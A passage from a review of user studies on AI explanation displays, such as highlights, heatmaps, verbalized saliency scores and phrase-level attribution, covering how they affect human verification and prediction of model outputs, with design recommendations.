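| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights were nearly 25% faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Results varied widely between students. With only about 30 people in each group, the gain of 6 percentage points on correct answers could easily be chance, but the loss of 17 points on wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance. Students with highlights may also have saved some of the time by checking less carefully.

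A single accuracy figure would not show this problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and people judge its answers as well as these students did. Out of 100 answers, they would judge about 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without, so the highlights would seem to help. But they would catch only 5 or 6 of the 10 mistakes with highlights, compared with 7 without. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly and catch no mistakes.

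By the same calculation, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve accuracy on real datasets, but warn of excessive trust in fields such as medicine and law. When people check answers to catch mistakes, the result for wrong answers matters more than overall accuracy.

Other explanations can have the same effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Explanations written by a model made them faster but worse at spotting wrong answers. Showing relevant passages from the document also saved time and was a better compromise between speed and accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not the AI was right.

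A differently designed experiment in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had a better result. It asked 125 students to judge worked solutions to school maths problems, with no time limit. One version gave each quantity its own colour, summarised the problem and showed one step at a time. Students who used it judged 80.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who read plain text.

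Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The display may simply have made students more suspicious. They also identified the faulty step more often, in 79.3% of cases against 66.1%, which is stronger evidence because suspicion alone would not achieve that. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the colours separately from the summary and the step controls.

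### Predicting what the model will do

Another test of a map is whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them how a model classified photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none. The students then predicted which photographs the model would classify correctly.

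The groups that saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group that saw no explanations. Students did better with two of the three other kinds of explanation, one showing how much a concept such as stripes mattered and the other showing what change to the photograph would change the answer. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, students rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three other kinds between 6.1 and 7.4.

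The title claims more than the experiment can show. The experiment used photographs, not text, and its "attention" maps were saliency maps made by methods such as LIME, not drawings of attention weights. With about 20 students per group, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) ran a comparable test with text in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed whether BERT had classified film reviews as positive or negative, and which of four topics it had assigned to news articles. They saw each text with its integrated gradients scores in one of four forms: a heatmap, a few extracted words, sentences from a template, or an explanation GPT-3.5 had written from the scores.

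| Form | Correct guesses, reviews | Correct guesses, news | Ease of understanding (1 to 7), reviews | Ease of understanding (1 to 7), news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | not tested | 4.00 | not tested |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

People could often guess BERT's answer just by reading the text, so the most informative cases are those that BERT got wrong. When BERT misjudged a review, someone who relied on their own reading would usually guess its answer incorrectly. With heatmaps, participants still guessed BERT's answer correctly in 74.5% of these cases, so they did learn something about the model from the heatmaps. With GPT-3.5's explanations, participants guessed correctly in 84.7% of them.

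Participants found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest to understand on both tasks, but on the news task they led to the fewest correct guesses. GPT-3.5 also misreported the maps, in one case changing "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the review explanations. The errors often came from treating a score that counts against the prediction as negative sentiment. It also mentioned fewer of the highest-scoring words, which can include function words that look odd as reasons. Leaving out these function words makes an explanation more plausible but less accurate as a description of the map.

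Template sentences avoid these errors because a program fills in the words by fixed rules, but participants found them less helpful than heatmaps. In ELIA, Eidt and Feldhus try to combine the advantages of both by letting a model write freely and then checking its claims against the scores.

### Letting the reader choose the unit

Most maps give every word its own score, even where the meaning depends on a whole phrase. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves. It removes different combinations of groups from the prompt, asks the model for ten answers each time and estimates each group's Shapley value from how often the answer changes.

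In one example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who doesn't eat raw meat to avoid a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences show which two sentences are relevant, but not which facts within them matter. The user therefore scores phrases separately, and phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" receive high scores.

CafGa also reports a fidelity score, based on how quickly the answer changes as the program removes or adds the highest-scoring groups. The score is a useful safeguard against users who regroup words until the map matches what they already believe. It rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the regrouping, but finer groups may score higher partly because the test can remove the decisive words without removing the rest of the sentence.

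Ten people made maps with the tool. Four machine learning experts then compared some of these maps with two automatic groupings of the same texts, and chose the human-made map as the most helpful 64% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it reflects four people's preferences and does not show that they understood the model better. The four novices among the ten users rated the tool's ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while the six with machine learning experience rated it 5.0.

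A developer can also group words because they carry the same information. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a city and its state, which the software can remove together and score as one unit. This avoids the problem of redundant clues such as "puppy" and "barked".

### Which design choices have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports using bars instead of shading when readers need to compare words of different lengths. Bars take up more room, so they suit a sentence better than a page.

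People judge a shade partly by the shades around it. A legend with fixed end points might help, but bars with fixed end points did not remove that habit, so a legend may not either. Some of Schuff and colleagues' participants also took very pale words to be unshaded, so a designer should either leave low-scoring words unshaded and state the cut-off, or let readers look up the scores. Putting the scores into sentences seems less useful. Participants in the study by Feldhus and colleagues rated that idea at about 2.5 out of 5.

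The choice of colours is mostly convention, since none of these experiments compared colour maps. Red meant "important" in the rating experiments, "unlikely" in GLTR and "uncertain" in the medical answers that Villavicencio and colleagues tested. CafGa's palette suits colour-blind readers, which is a good reason to choose it even without an experiment on how well people read the scores.

Scoring single words is also largely a convention. The neighbour effects and the experts' preferences both support scoring phrases instead, though neither result is strong. Practice may also help, as ratings in the German experiment levelled off after about 75 sentences. A new user's first readings may therefore differ from later ones.

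HoT's tags, a saliency score and a token's probability can all produce the same coloured word, which is a reason to add a caption. No experiment here tested whether a caption prevents misreading. A one-line caption such as "Darker words lower the probability of 'Paris' more when removed" gives the quantity shown, the target word and the method.
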